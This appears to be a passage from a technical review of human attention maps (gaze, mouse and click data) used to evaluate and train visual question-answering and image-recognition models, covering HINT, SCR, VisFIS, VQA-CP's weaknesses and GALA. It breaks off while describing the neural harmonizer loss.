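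Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021), in *VQA-MHUG*, tracked the eyes of 49 people as they read a question and then examined the picture for as long as they liked. The dataset covers 3,990 questions, with three people per question. Two people's gaze maps had a rank correlation of 0.769, compared with 0.623 for mouse maps. The gaze maps had a correlation of 0.473 with a blob at the center of the picture. Controlling for that blob with the partial-correlation formula leaves a correlation of about 0.70 between people, so their agreement doesn't come mainly from looking at the middle of the picture.

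Gaze and mouse maps agree less well with each other. For the same questions, gaze correlated with the VQA-HAT maps at 0.612. It correlated slightly better, at 0.634, with maps from SALICON, a dataset in which people moved a mouse over blurred pictures with no question to answer. The difference is small and the two sets of pictures are not the same, but one would expect maps made for the same question to match gaze clearly better. This is probably because gaze includes a lot of the looking around that people do with any picture. Sood and colleagues also think the mouse maps mark too large an area.

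So gaze gives higher agreement, but part of that agreement is about how to explore a picture. To check that the gaze maps contained the evidence, Sood and colleagues used them to mask 300 pictures and showed these to two new participants. These participants answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the full pictures. With about 600 answers, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

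The dataset also records gaze on the words of the question, which earlier datasets did not. Sood and colleagues compared this gaze with the attention weights of five question-answering models. Average correlations were between −0.13 and −0.04 for three models and about 0.23 and 0.25 for the other two. All five models, however, were more likely to answer a question correctly when their attention to its words was closer to people's. Similarity to human attention on the picture predicted correct answers for only three models, and the most accurate model had the least human-like attention to pictures.

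Sood and colleagues' regression can't establish their inference that making attention to text more human-like would improve the models. A short, plainly worded question may be easy to answer and also leave little room for attention patterns to differ, so human-like attention and correct answers could occur together even if neither affected the other. Eye movements over text also reflect the mechanics of reading, because people look longer at long and rare words whether or not these matter for the answer.

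### How close current models come

More recent models often seem to match human gaze closely, but a high score can mean little. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 49 people as they looked at 200 photographs that each included at least one person. One group described the scene, and the other chose a person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. These are captioning tasks, so the results apply to question answering only by analogy.

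Christian and colleagues compared each model's attention with each participant's gaze and expressed the result as a percentage of the average correlation between two participants. They then repeated the comparison, using partial correlation to remove centre bias. Two of the maps they tested involve no trained model: the average gaze on all the other pictures, and the outlines of the people in the picture.

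| Map | Person's attention | Description | Person's attention, centre removed | Description, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gaze on other pictures | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| Best small captioning model | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |

On the description task, Molmo, an open model with about seven billion parameters, scored no higher than a map that does not depend on the picture. Its advantage appears only with the centre removed. Even then, a high score need not mean that the model selects evidence as people do, because rank correlation does not measure how concentrated attention is. The best small model spread its attention almost evenly over 195 of the picture's 196 cells, while people concentrated theirs on the equivalent of 18 to 26.

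The percentages also depend on what counts as 100%, which here is the correlation between two participants' gaze maps, only 0.272 on one task and 0.248 on the other. As with the network that outscored people on VQA-HAT, a perfect predictor of the average map could score much higher, up to √0.272, or 0.52, on the first task. The outlines' 98% is therefore only about half of what is possible. These tasks were more open than those in the earlier studies, and the maps had 256 by 256 points instead of a 14 by 14 grid, so the low correlations don't show that these participants agreed less than Sood and colleagues' participants did.

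With large models, it is also hard to determine which regions the model relied on. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) introduced a method that combines attention weights with gradients across all of a model's layers and all the words of its answer. On Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter model, the resulting maps correlated with the VQA-HAT maps at 0.250. Raw attention weights from the same model gave 0.015, and an older method that also combines attention with gradients gave −0.153, or 0.171 when restricted to the last 12 layers. Earlier researchers had reported −0.20 with another method on a different model, and concluded that such models focus on very different regions from people. Shen argues that the explanation method was at fault. The spread of results on a single model supports this, but it also means that all of these numbers depend partly on the method used.

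A correlation of 0.250 is about what Das and colleagues found for the much weaker models of 2016. The correlation is slightly less impressive than it looks because Shen compared the model with the average of three people's maps, which contains less noise than a single map and allows a correlation of up to about 0.91. Years of progress at answering questions about images have not obviously made the models' evidence more like people's, at least as far as these methods can measure.

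Shen also tested whether the regions that people marked matter to the model. The first test deleted image patches in the order set by each map, so lower confidence is better. Over the first 30% of patches, the model's confidence in its original answer averaged 0.589 on a normalised scale with the human maps and 0.617 with GLIMPSE. The second test started from a blurred picture and restored the patches, so higher is better, and the human maps scored 0.502 against 0.424 for GLIMPSE. The human maps therefore identified regions that affected the model's answers better than GLIMPSE's explanation of the model did, even though the correlation between the two was low. However, Shen did not test a map that marks only the centre of the image, and removing the middle of a photograph might lower confidence almost as much.

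### Many sufficient regions, none of them necessary

Models sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do without making a mistake. Shen gives two examples in which Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly from regions that people had not emphasised. When asked what type of court a tennis match was on, people concentrated on the player, while the model relied on the orange surface and the lines. When asked whether rowers were going forward or backward, people concentrated on the boat, while the model relied on the oars and the splash. The model's region is the better evidence for the tennis question, because the surface identifies a clay court. Training the model to match the human map would have moved it away from that evidence.

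Das and colleagues raised the underlying problem when they published VQA-HAT. If a region is sufficient to answer the question, so is any larger region that contains it. They argue that looking for the smallest sufficient region doesn't solve this, because the search is ill-posed for pixels. If one blacks out random pixels, people will probably still be able to answer.

A region is sufficient if a person can answer from it alone, and necessary if a person can't answer without it. Suppose a picture shows a cat and the question is what animal it is. The head and the body are each sufficient, but neither is necessary. If the question is whether a tank top and a street sign have the same colour, each object is necessary but not sufficient. Telling workers to reveal as little as possible works well for the second question. For the first, one worker may reveal the head and another the body, so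 their maps will hardly correlate even though both are right.

Some of what the noise ceiling counts as random error therefore comes from people choosing between equally good pieces of evidence. Averaging across workers helps here by collecting the alternatives rather than by cancelling mistakes, so it fails if nearly everyone makes the same choice. For example, if all the workers reveal the cat's head, a loss that penalises reliance on unmarked regions will teach the model to ignore the body, and the model will do worse on pictures where the head is hidden.

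Das and colleagues asked what unit, other than pixels, would make it meaningful to call a region necessary. One possible answer is whole objects, which Chen and colleagues use. A box around the cat contains both the head and the body, so nobody has to choose between them. But whole objects don't work for every question. When the answer to "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?" is no, there is no bottle to put a box around, and Chen and colleagues substitute objects that often appear in the same scenes as bottles. The real evidence is that there is no bottle anywhere one could be. Counting questions have the same problem, because a worker who sharpens three players has not shown that there isn't a fourth.

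## Training question-answering models on human attention maps

A human attention map that misses good evidence can still be worth training on if the model would otherwise ignore the picture, as question-answering models often do. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives the example of questions that begin "what sport". About 40% of them have the answer "tennis", so a model can do fairly well on them by using the wording of the question as a shortcut and answering "tennis" every time.

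In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues published VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), a test on which this shortcut fails. They sorted the questions in the standard dataset, VQA v2, into types by their first few words, grouped each type by answer, and assigned the groups at random to a training set or a test set. The most common answer to "what sport" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. Most researchers in this dispute started from UpDn, a model that finds up to 36 regions in a picture with an object detector, weights them according to the question, and chooses from a fixed list of answers. UpDn gets about 63% of questions right on VQA v2 and about 40% on VQA-CP.

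Two methods that train on human maps raised the VQA-CP score by between seven and ten points. The dispute is about why.

### Two losses for using the maps

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, start by turning each human map into a score for every region. If E_in is the average attention inside the region and E_out the average outside it, the score is

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

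A region that gets three times as much attention as the rest of the picture therefore scores 0.75. The model's own importance score for region r, written αᵣ, is the gradient of its output for the correct answer with respect to the region's features, added up over those features. The two scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Let S be the set of pairs in which people ranked region r above region r′ but the model ranked r′ above r. Training minimises

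L = Σ₍ᵣ′,ᵣ₎∈S |αᵣ′ − αᵣ| + λ L_task

where L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers.

Selvaraju and colleagues used a ranking loss to align a model's gradient-based importance scores for image regions with the VQA-HAT maps, which people had made by sharpening blurred photographs. The maps covered only about 6% of the questions, but accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same loss to the model's attention weights did not improve accuracy (39.37%). Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention step can still produce an answer that doesn't depend on the image. They checked this by masking regions one at a time and recording how much the model's score for its answer changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient-based scores and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

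However, the gradients barely became more human-like. On test pictures, their rank correlation with the human maps rose from 0.007 to 0.06. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as better visual grounding, which means relying on the parts of the picture relevant to the question. But such a small change is unlikely to have caused a seven-point gain.

Wu and Mooney noticed that a model can rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. When the model UpDn was asked what a man was eating, it relied on the banana in his hand but answered "hot dog", which was a much more common answer than "banana" in training. They found that for 35.5% of test questions, UpDn gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key region than the right answer was.

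Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), therefore has two losses. It first uses the human map to choose a set I of six candidate regions. Let S(a, i) be the sensitivity of answer a to region i, again a sum of gradients. With a as the correct answer, the first loss is

L_infl = min over i in I of Σ_{j not in I} max( S(a, j) − S(a, i), 0 )

This is zero as soon as one of the six candidates matters at least as much as every region outside the set. It is a weaker demand than HINT's, which asks the model to reproduce the whole human ranking. The second loss takes the candidate i* that does best on the first one, and up to five wrong answers b that the model rates above the right answer:

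L_crit = Σ_b w_b ( S(b, i*) − S(a, i*) )

The weight w_b is small if the two answers mean nearly the same thing, such as "cow" and "cattle". In a photograph of a bathroom, the second loss makes the sink count more towards "bathroom" and less towards "bedroom", the most common room in the training data.

SCR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.17% with the human maps. Wu and Mooney also tried choosing the candidate regions from the nouns in people's written explanations, which gave 49.45%, and from the nouns in the question and answer alone, which gave 48.47%. The question-and-answer version achieved 93% of the gain from the human maps, although it used no human evidence judgments and its candidates included only 54% of the objects highlighted in those maps.

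### The same gain from random maps

Shrestha and colleagues then ran the random-evidence controls that were missing. They trained HINT and SCR on inverted scores (1 − s), on random scores that stayed the same throughout training, and on random scores that they redrew on every pass through the data. For SCR, the human evidence was the regions named in written explanations. Each figure is an average over five runs on VQA-CP:

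| Evidence | HINT, training set | HINT, test set | SCR, training set | SCR, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

UpDn without either method scored 84.0% on the training set and 40.1% on the test set, so all eight versions improved test accuracy by eight or nine points. No difference between human evidence and a replacement was statistically significant (p ≥ 0.3). Training a model to rely on exactly the regions people had ignored worked as well as training it to rely on those they had chosen.

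The form of HINT's loss suggests how this can happen. Halving all the gradients halves the loss but leaves their ranking unchanged, so a model can reduce the loss without producing the ranking that the loss is meant to enforce.

Shrestha and colleagues' explanation is that both methods make the model forget how frequent each answer was in training. Forgetting this could raise test accuracy without making the model any better at reading the picture. Suppose that for some type of yes/no question, 80% of the answers are "no" in training but only 20% are in the test, and that the picture gives the model a clue that is right three times out of four. In training, the frequencies favour "no" by four to one, while a clue pointing to "yes" favours "yes" by only three to one, so the model does best by always answering "no". That gets 80% right in training and 20% in the test. A model that forgot the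 frequencies would follow the clue and get 75% right on both, which is 55 points higher in the test.

In this example, training accuracy falls as test accuracy rises, and Shrestha and colleagues saw the same pattern in every version they trained. If a model had learned to find the right evidence, its training accuracy should not have fallen by eight to fourteen points.

They then tried to produce the effect with no maps. Let p be the model's scores for all the candidate answers and y the correct scores, and let BCE be binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of the error in such scores. Their loss was

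L = BCE(p, y) + λ BCE(p, 0)

The second term pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the right one. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%, higher than HINT achieved with human maps. Training accuracy fell to 78.0%.

The gains were also concentrated in yes/no questions, as the explanation predicts. The more frequent answer to these questions is "no" in the VQA-CP training set and "yes" in the test set. Accuracy on them rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and to 70.3% with SCR, while accuracy on open-ended questions rose from 47.2% to 47.5% and 48.0%, respectively. The published scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, so they would account for about seven points of HINT's eight-point gain and nearly all of SCR's nine-point gain.

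SCR's overall scores with human and random evidence are the same only because differences between question types cancel out. On open-ended questions, which are the hardest to guess, SCR scored 48.0% with human evidence and 45.1% with random evidence, but human evidence was only 0.8 points better than no evidence supervision. On yes/no questions, SCR scored 70.3% with human evidence and 74.7% with random evidence.

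HINT shows a similar difference on VQA v2, where answer frequencies are the same in training and test, so remembering them helps. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with human maps and to about 59.5% with random ones. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight gain on VQA v2, but Shrestha and colleagues saw a gain only when they fine-tuned on the whole training set. When they used only the questions that have maps, as they did for VQA-CP, accuracy dropped steadily during training.

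Training on human maps made HINT's explanations somewhat more plausible. Their rank correlation with human maps was 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 after training on random maps and 0.01 for UpDn. But when HINT trained on human maps answered correctly, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones 70% of the time. With SCR, training on inverted evidence gave a slightly higher correlation than training on human evidence (0.06 against 0.03).

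### How far VQA-CP can be trusted

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that much of the work on VQA-CP has this problem, whether or not it uses human maps. Three of them had also written the study of random maps, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

Answer frequencies in the VQA-CP training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other. To show how much this reveals about the test answers, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that doesn't use the image. It identifies the question type from the first few words and then guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It answered 83% of the yes/no questions correctly, well above HINT and SCR. It got almost no open-ended questions right, so they recommend testing on those alone.

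Researchers could also have exploited the inversion unintentionally. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most of them used the test set to choose settings such as the weight of a penalty or when to stop training. They then usually measured in-distribution accuracy by retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced. Because this tests a different model, it can hide a large loss in the original model's in-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues instead held back some of the VQA-CP training questions and tried a simple penalty that discourages the right answer when a question is paired with the wrong picture. The setting that worked best on the test set raised accuracy there from 38.8% to 55.4%, but lowered accuracy on the held-back questions from 64.7% to 54.2%.

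Shrestha and colleagues also point out a possible leak. The training questions that have human attention maps have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set, so fine-tuning on them could improve accuracy regardless of what the maps show. This would help models trained on human and random maps alike, and anyone comparing HINT only with UpDn would attribute the gain to the maps. The leak can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty that uses no maps reached 48.2% accuracy when they applied it to the entire training set.

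So the gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CP are not evidence that human attention maps are good training targets. The maps could still be useful, since a better method might have extracted more from them.

### A method that does worse with random marks

Ying and colleagues developed VisFIS, a training method that combines the usual task loss with four objectives. Each objective uses labels that mark the regions of a picture as important or unimportant. "Hiding" a region means replacing all its features with −1.

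The sufficiency objective trains the model to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions. The uncertainty objective trains it to give all answers about the same probability when it sees only the unimportant ones. An invariance penalty pushes the gradients at unimportant regions towards zero, much as Ross and colleagues' penalty did. An alignment objective rewards similarity between the gradients and the human importance scores. HINT and SCR act only on gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes in the input, but the first two objectives train the model on pictures with whole regions removed.

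Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes, so the exact outlines of the relevant objects are known. For GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the relevant objects come from annotations of the scene and from the program that generated each question. The third dataset is VQA-HAT, with its human maps, on which they used only open-ended questions. They divided each dataset so that answer frequencies differed between training and the out-of-distribution test, and they chose settings on separate data that resembled the training set. Out-of-distribution accuracy was:

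| Method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| UpDn, random regions hidden in training | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| SCR | 37.31% | 31.61% | 28.26% |
| VisFIS | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

HINT and SCR helped little, if at all, under these rules, but VisFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets. VisFIS also raised in-distribution accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points, whereas Shrestha and colleagues' versions of HINT and SCR had gained test accuracy but lost training accuracy. With random marks, VisFIS was less accurate than UpDn in every comparison.

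If the control's marks are random and fixed, the sufficiency objective trains the model to answer from a picture in which the evidence is often hidden, every time that question comes up. This is likely to harm the model, and a method will always look good next to a control that has been harmed. On CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues also randomised the marks for one objective at a time. Random marks for sufficiency lowered accuracy to 36.70%, slightly below UpDn. Accuracy was 39.58% with random marks for alignment and 41.87% with random marks for uncertainty. Random marks for the invariance penalty gave 44.20%, slightly more than the correct marks did. At least in this combination, then, penalising gradients at unimportant regions did not depend on knowing which regions were unimportant.

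The second row of the table controls more fairly for the benefit of seeing incomplete pictures. For that row, Ying and colleagues hid different regions at random throughout training, without using any marks. Random hiding accounts for about a third of the gain on CLEVR-XAI and a quarter of the gain on VQA-HAT. Accurate marks therefore added about 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, and human maps added about 1.9 points on VQA-HAT. The gain from human maps is small, but it is the best evidence among these experiments that they can make a model's answers more accurate on unfamiliar data.

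Out-of-distribution accuracy rose over UpDn by 6.98 points with exact masks on CLEVR-XAI, but by only 2.45 with human maps on VQA-HAT. Errors in the human maps may not explain this difference, because the datasets differ in other ways. VQA-HAT has photographs instead of simple shapes, a much larger vocabulary, and 36,000 training questions, compared with 83,000 in CLEVR-XAI. Ying and colleagues also tuned their method on CLEVR-XAI. When they split CLEVR-XAI at random in three other ways, the gain shrank to between 2.4 and 3.4 points, about the same as with the human maps. Measuring the effect of annotators' errors directly would require both exact and human marks for the same pictures.

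The gain also depends on the model. LXMERT, which was pretrained on many images paired with text, scored 73.76% on the out-of-distribution part of CLEVR-XAI without VisFIS and 74.83% with it.

### More accurate and less plausible

Ying and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the simple form of Selvaraju and colleagues' assumption that training on human maps works by making the model's evidence more like people's. A close match with the correct evidence went with correct answers only where the explanation was faithful. Across whole models on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14.

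Ranking these models by how plausible their explanations looked would have put the most accurate one, VisFIS, last. On a plausibility scale where 100 means the same ranking of regions as the correct marks, VisFIS scored 22.67, while UpDn, the model it started from, scored 28.82. Using the alignment objective alone gave the highest plausibility, 37.20, but an out-of-distribution accuracy of 41.61%, about two points below VisFIS.

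Ying and colleagues measured three other proposed signs that a model is "right for the right reasons": accuracy when only the important regions are visible, confidence when only the unimportant ones are, and whether answers stay the same when unimportant regions change. VisFIS improved all three, but training with randomly hidden regions improved the first nearly as much. With only the important regions visible, UpDn answered 48.8% of questions correctly, the model trained with random hiding 73.6%, and VisFIS 76.7%, so much of the gain in accuracy must come from practice with incomplete pictures.

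Ying and colleagues used measurements on familiar data to predict how well a large set of UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI would cope with unfamiliar data, and the three right-reason measures did not improve the predictions. In-distribution accuracy alone correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy at 0.863. Adding the three measures lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852, and the best of the three on its own reached only 0.333. Adding the model's average confidence raised the correlation to 0.907, though it did not help for LXMERT.

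### Passing the tests without the evidence

Out-of-distribution accuracy also has a weakness, because changing the answer frequencies blocks only one kind of shortcut. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that a proper test should be impossible to pass without grounding. They sorted models' answers on several common tests by whether each answer was correct and whether the model had relied on the relevant image regions.

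One of these tests was GQA-CP-large, which Ying and colleagues created. UpDn scored 64.53% on its in-distribution part, with 45.89 of those points coming from badly grounded answers. On the out-of-distribution part, it scored 44.60%, with 29.66 points from badly grounded answers. Changing the answer frequencies therefore lowered the share of correct answers that were badly grounded only from 71% to 67%. LXMERT scored higher on the out-of-distribution part, at 53.51%, but 36.22 of those points came from badly grounded answers.

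Some of these answers may have been better grounded than the label suggests. The model that recognised a tennis court from its surface used good evidence that people hadn't emphasised, and a measure based on annotated regions can count such an answer as badly grounded. But two thirds of all correct answers are unlikely to be like this.

Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by editing the model's input, which in their version of GQA is a list of objects, each with a name, attributes and position. For questions whose answer is an object's name, such as "cat", they changed that object to another of the same kind, such as a dog or a bird. This changes the correct answer but not the question, so a model that guesses from the question will be wrong. UpDn's accuracy was 40.1% with the original inputs and 16.3% with the edited ones. Only 3.7 of those 16.3 points came from badly grounded answers.

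When the training inputs were corrected so that the object list always described the relevant objects accurately, accuracy on the edited questions rose to 64.4% without any loss that rewards reliance on particular regions. If an object detector has labelled the cat as a cushion, training a model to rely on that region will not help it answer "cat". Some of the disappointing results with human maps may therefore be due to errors in what the models received from the marked regions, which better marks would not have fixed.

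### Training current models on gaze

Vision-language models, which write their answers as text, have revived interest in training on human attention maps. Researchers now mostly use eye tracking, and not all of them run random-evidence controls.

Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (*ChartGaze*, 2025) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they answered yes/no questions about charts. They then fine-tuned four models with a penalty on the squared difference between the model's attention and the human gaze map. The penalty gives an error at the most-viewed point 11 times the weight of an error where nobody looked. Compared with fine-tuning on the answers alone, this raised accuracy by 1.19, 1.54 and 2.56 points for three of the models. The largest gain equals about 24 more correct answers on the 922 held-out examples. The fourth model, which had already been trained on more than 120,000 charts,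 gained an insignificant 0.18 points.

Salamatian and colleagues compared a model without fine-tuning with models fine-tuned on answers alone and on answers and gaze. They did not test shuffled gaze, so the gains could be another case of a penalty that helps regardless of what the map shows. *Gaze-VLM* (2025), a method for video filmed from the wearer's point of view, attributes its better task performance to attention that is closer to human gaze, because the overlap between the two rose from 42% to 68%. But the training loss rewards this overlap, so the increase confirms that the loss worked. Showing that the overlap improved the answers would require a comparison with training on gaze from the wrong video.

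Control experiments have been more favourable to gaze in work on computer code. *EyeMulator* (2025) describes language models for code trained on data weighted by human gaze. Randomising the weights lowered scores by 0.9% to 20.4% in five comparisons. Reading code has little in common with looking at photographs, but the result shows that gaze can contain information that random weights lack.

In the most informative experiment on images, *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched for something in a large picture. They then gave a large model each picture and question, with a list of the points where the person's eyes had rested, and had it write a chain of reasoning in which every step refers to a point in the picture. Finally, they trained a smaller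 model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to produce such reasoning from the picture and question alone.

Sarch and colleagues varied how closely the large model had to follow human gaze. They measured the smaller model's accuracy on six benchmarks. They also measured, in bits per fixation, how well the points it referred to predicted where people looked. A uniform guess scores zero, and using half of the human data to predict the other half scores 1.97.

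| How the large model used gaze | Accuracy | Match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| A reasoning step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| The same, with gaze from other examples | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Gaze as a suggestion, free to skip or add points | 65.3% | 0.84 |

The second and third rows show plausibility without any benefit to accuracy. Following every fixation made the model's evidence the most human-like of all, but its answers were no better than when the gaze came from a different picture, and both versions were far less accurate than using no gaze. People's eyes return to things they have already seen and rest on things they go on to reject, so a model that has to give a reason for every fixation learns many useless steps.

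Treating gaze as a suggestion worked better, with accuracy 1.1 points higher than without gaze. The shuffled gaze in the table was used with the rule that every fixation needs a reasoning step, so it doesn't test whether this smaller gain depended on where people looked. Nearly all of the gain came from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%, while accuracy on charts fell by half a point. The error margins of about 0.2 points come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

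The gain in accuracy disappeared when Sarch and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with rewards almost entirely for correct answers and none for matching human gaze. The versions with and without gaze training both reached 68.8% accuracy. The version first trained on human gaze still matched it better, at 1.15 bits against 0.99, and its statements about the points it referred to were more often true of the picture.

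## Clicks and fixations as targets for object recognition

Object recognition is in one way a cleaner test of human maps than question answering, because there is no question whose wording could give away the answer. A network classifies a photograph into one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the standard dataset for the task. Researchers have also collected far more human maps for object recognition, mostly through games in which players mark the evidence.

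In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) paired online players in a game called Clicktionary. The teacher saw a photograph and moved the mouse over it to uncover small squares for the student, who started with a blank picture and typed the object's name on recognising it. Pairs scored better if they needed fewer squares, so teachers had a reason to choose well. A round ended only when the uncovered parts were enough for the student to recognise the object. For a picture of glasses, teachers uncovered the frame more than the lenses.

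When the researchers split 46 players into two random groups and averaged each group's maps, the two averages had a rank correlation of 0.88. Each average covers about 11 pairs, so by the Spearman-Brown formula, two individual maps would correlate at roughly 0.4. Some of the disagreement came from differences in skill. Pairs who needed few squares had maps concentrated on smaller areas, and they agreed with each other more than pairs who needed many.

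Clicktionary produced maps for only a few hundred images because it needed two people online at once. In *Learning What and Where to Attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player saw a photograph with its category written above and painted over the parts most informative for recognising the object. The network received only those parts, slightly enlarged. The round ended when the right category was among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Players earned points for the time left, and top scorers won gift cards. Over eight months, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, about 2.4 maps per image.

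ClickMe maps are less well validated than Clicktionary maps. The network recognised the object in only about half of the rounds, and the dataset includes the maps from failed rounds. ClickMe players also knew the answer and could see the whole picture, like the workers who made the least useful maps for VQA-HAT.

Players of the game seem to have painted what they already believed to be informative, rather than learning what suits the network. The 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and second halves of their play, so they did not improve over hundreds of rounds.

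Linsley and colleagues blurred the maps and compared those of two random players for the same image. The average rank correlation was 0.58. It was 0.18 when the two players' maps came from different images, which reflects where players paint regardless of the image, such as in the middle. If we treat one minus the correlation as disagreement, the chance-corrected agreement is 1 − 0.42/0.82, or about 0.49.

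### Faces and fronts

To check that the painted parts were informative, Linsley and colleagues flashed pictures to 120 online workers, who had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. The pictures showed only the parts that people had ranked highest, against scrambled noise. Workers reached their best performance with 6% of the picture's pixels visible when the parts were chosen from click maps, but needed the full image when the parts were chosen from the task-free SALICON mouse maps.

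So the clicks identify parts that are sufficient for telling animals from objects such as couches and umbrellas. Classifying ImageNet images requires much finer distinctions, such as those between border collies, huskies, English foxhounds and miniature poodles. A glimpse of a muzzle that is enough to recognize an animal may not be enough to identify its breed. The comparison with SALICON also does not show whether other parts of the animal, equal in size, would have worked as well as the ones people painted.

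This matters because players shared strong preferences. They nearly always painted animals' faces, even on snakes, whose faces are not prominent. On vehicles and other objects, they favoured the front and distinguishing parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels.

Faces are often good evidence. Dog breeds differ in their muzzles and ears, and a face is less likely than a flank to be mistaken for something else. But the games gave players little reason to learn when another part would be better evidence. Clicktionary accepted "dog" for a border collie, so a teacher could do well by always uncovering the face, without showing anything specific to the breed. ClickMe required the exact category to be among the network's five guesses, but players did not improve with practice. They still chose a snake's head, though its species may be easier to identify from the pattern on its body.

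The preference for faces looks partly like knowledge and partly like the kind of shared theory that Nisbett and Wilson found in people's explanations of their own judgments. Agreement between people can't distinguish knowledge from a shared theory. A direct test would be to cover the animals' faces and ask people who know the breeds to name them, then repeat this with equally large patches of the body covered instead. If choosing faces were only a habit, covering them would barely reduce people's accuracy, and a network trained to ignore the body would be losing good evidence.

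### Training on click maps

Linsley and colleagues added a component called GALA to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which detects local patterns and combines them layer by layer. GALA is an attention module: it strengthens or weakens features depending on what they are and where they occur. Let Aₗ be the strength of attention at each position in layer l, and let Rₗ be the click map shrunk to the same size. The training loss was

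L = L_task + λ Σₗ ‖ Rₗ/‖Rₗ‖ − Aₗ/‖Aₗ‖ ‖

Dividing each map by its own length makes the loss depend on where attention goes rather than its overall strength. The researchers trained some networks only on images with click maps and others on all of ImageNet, about 15% of which had them. Their controls included boxes drawn around the clicked area, which keep the rough location but lose the detail. Match is a network's correlation with the click maps, expressed as a percentage of the 0.58 correlation between two players.

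| Network and training target | Error, images with maps | Match with click maps | Error, all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no maps | 63.68% | 43.61% | 28.60% |
| ResNet-50, click maps | 61.32% | 31.18% | not reported |
| GALA, no maps | 53.90% | 64.21% | 27.28% |
| GALA, boxes | 58.14% | 76.42% | 27.24% |
| GALA, click maps | 49.29% | 88.56% | 26.17% |

Click maps lowered GALA's error by 4.6 points on the ImageNet subset and by 1.1 points on the full set. The 1.1-point gain matters more in practice, because ordinary training on the full set gives much better results than any network achieved on the subset.

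The boxes are a useful but flawed control. On the subset, they raised the error by 4.2 points over training without maps, while making the network's attention more like people's. The 8.9-point difference between boxes and click maps therefore exaggerates the value of the clicks. A single stray click can stretch a box far beyond the object, and Linsley and colleagues had chosen λ by testing click maps, so a weaker penalty might have suited the boxes better. On all of ImageNet, the boxes neither helped nor hurt. This fairer comparison suggests that the detail in the clicks lowered the error by about a point.

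The researchers did not test shuffled click maps, in which each image gets another image's map. Shuffled maps would have the same size, smoothness and preference for the middle as the real maps, which boxes do not. Without this control, some of the gain could come from training attention to concentrate on a small area, wherever it is. The accuracy tests were also all in-distribution. The researchers tried the networks on photographs from another dataset, COCO, but measured only how well the networks' attention overlapped with the outlines of objects, not their accuracy. The overlap score rose from 0.03 to 0.26, a large gain in plausibility.

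### The neural harmonizer

GALA requires a special component. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, wanted a loss that would work on any network, and used the input gradient as the measure of what a network relies on. Their method, the neural harmonizer, minimises

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + L_task + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

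where g is the network's gradient map and φ the click map. Pᵢ shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the network can match people at a coarse scale without copying every pixel of an imprecise click. The function z subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. Only areas of above-average importance therefore count.

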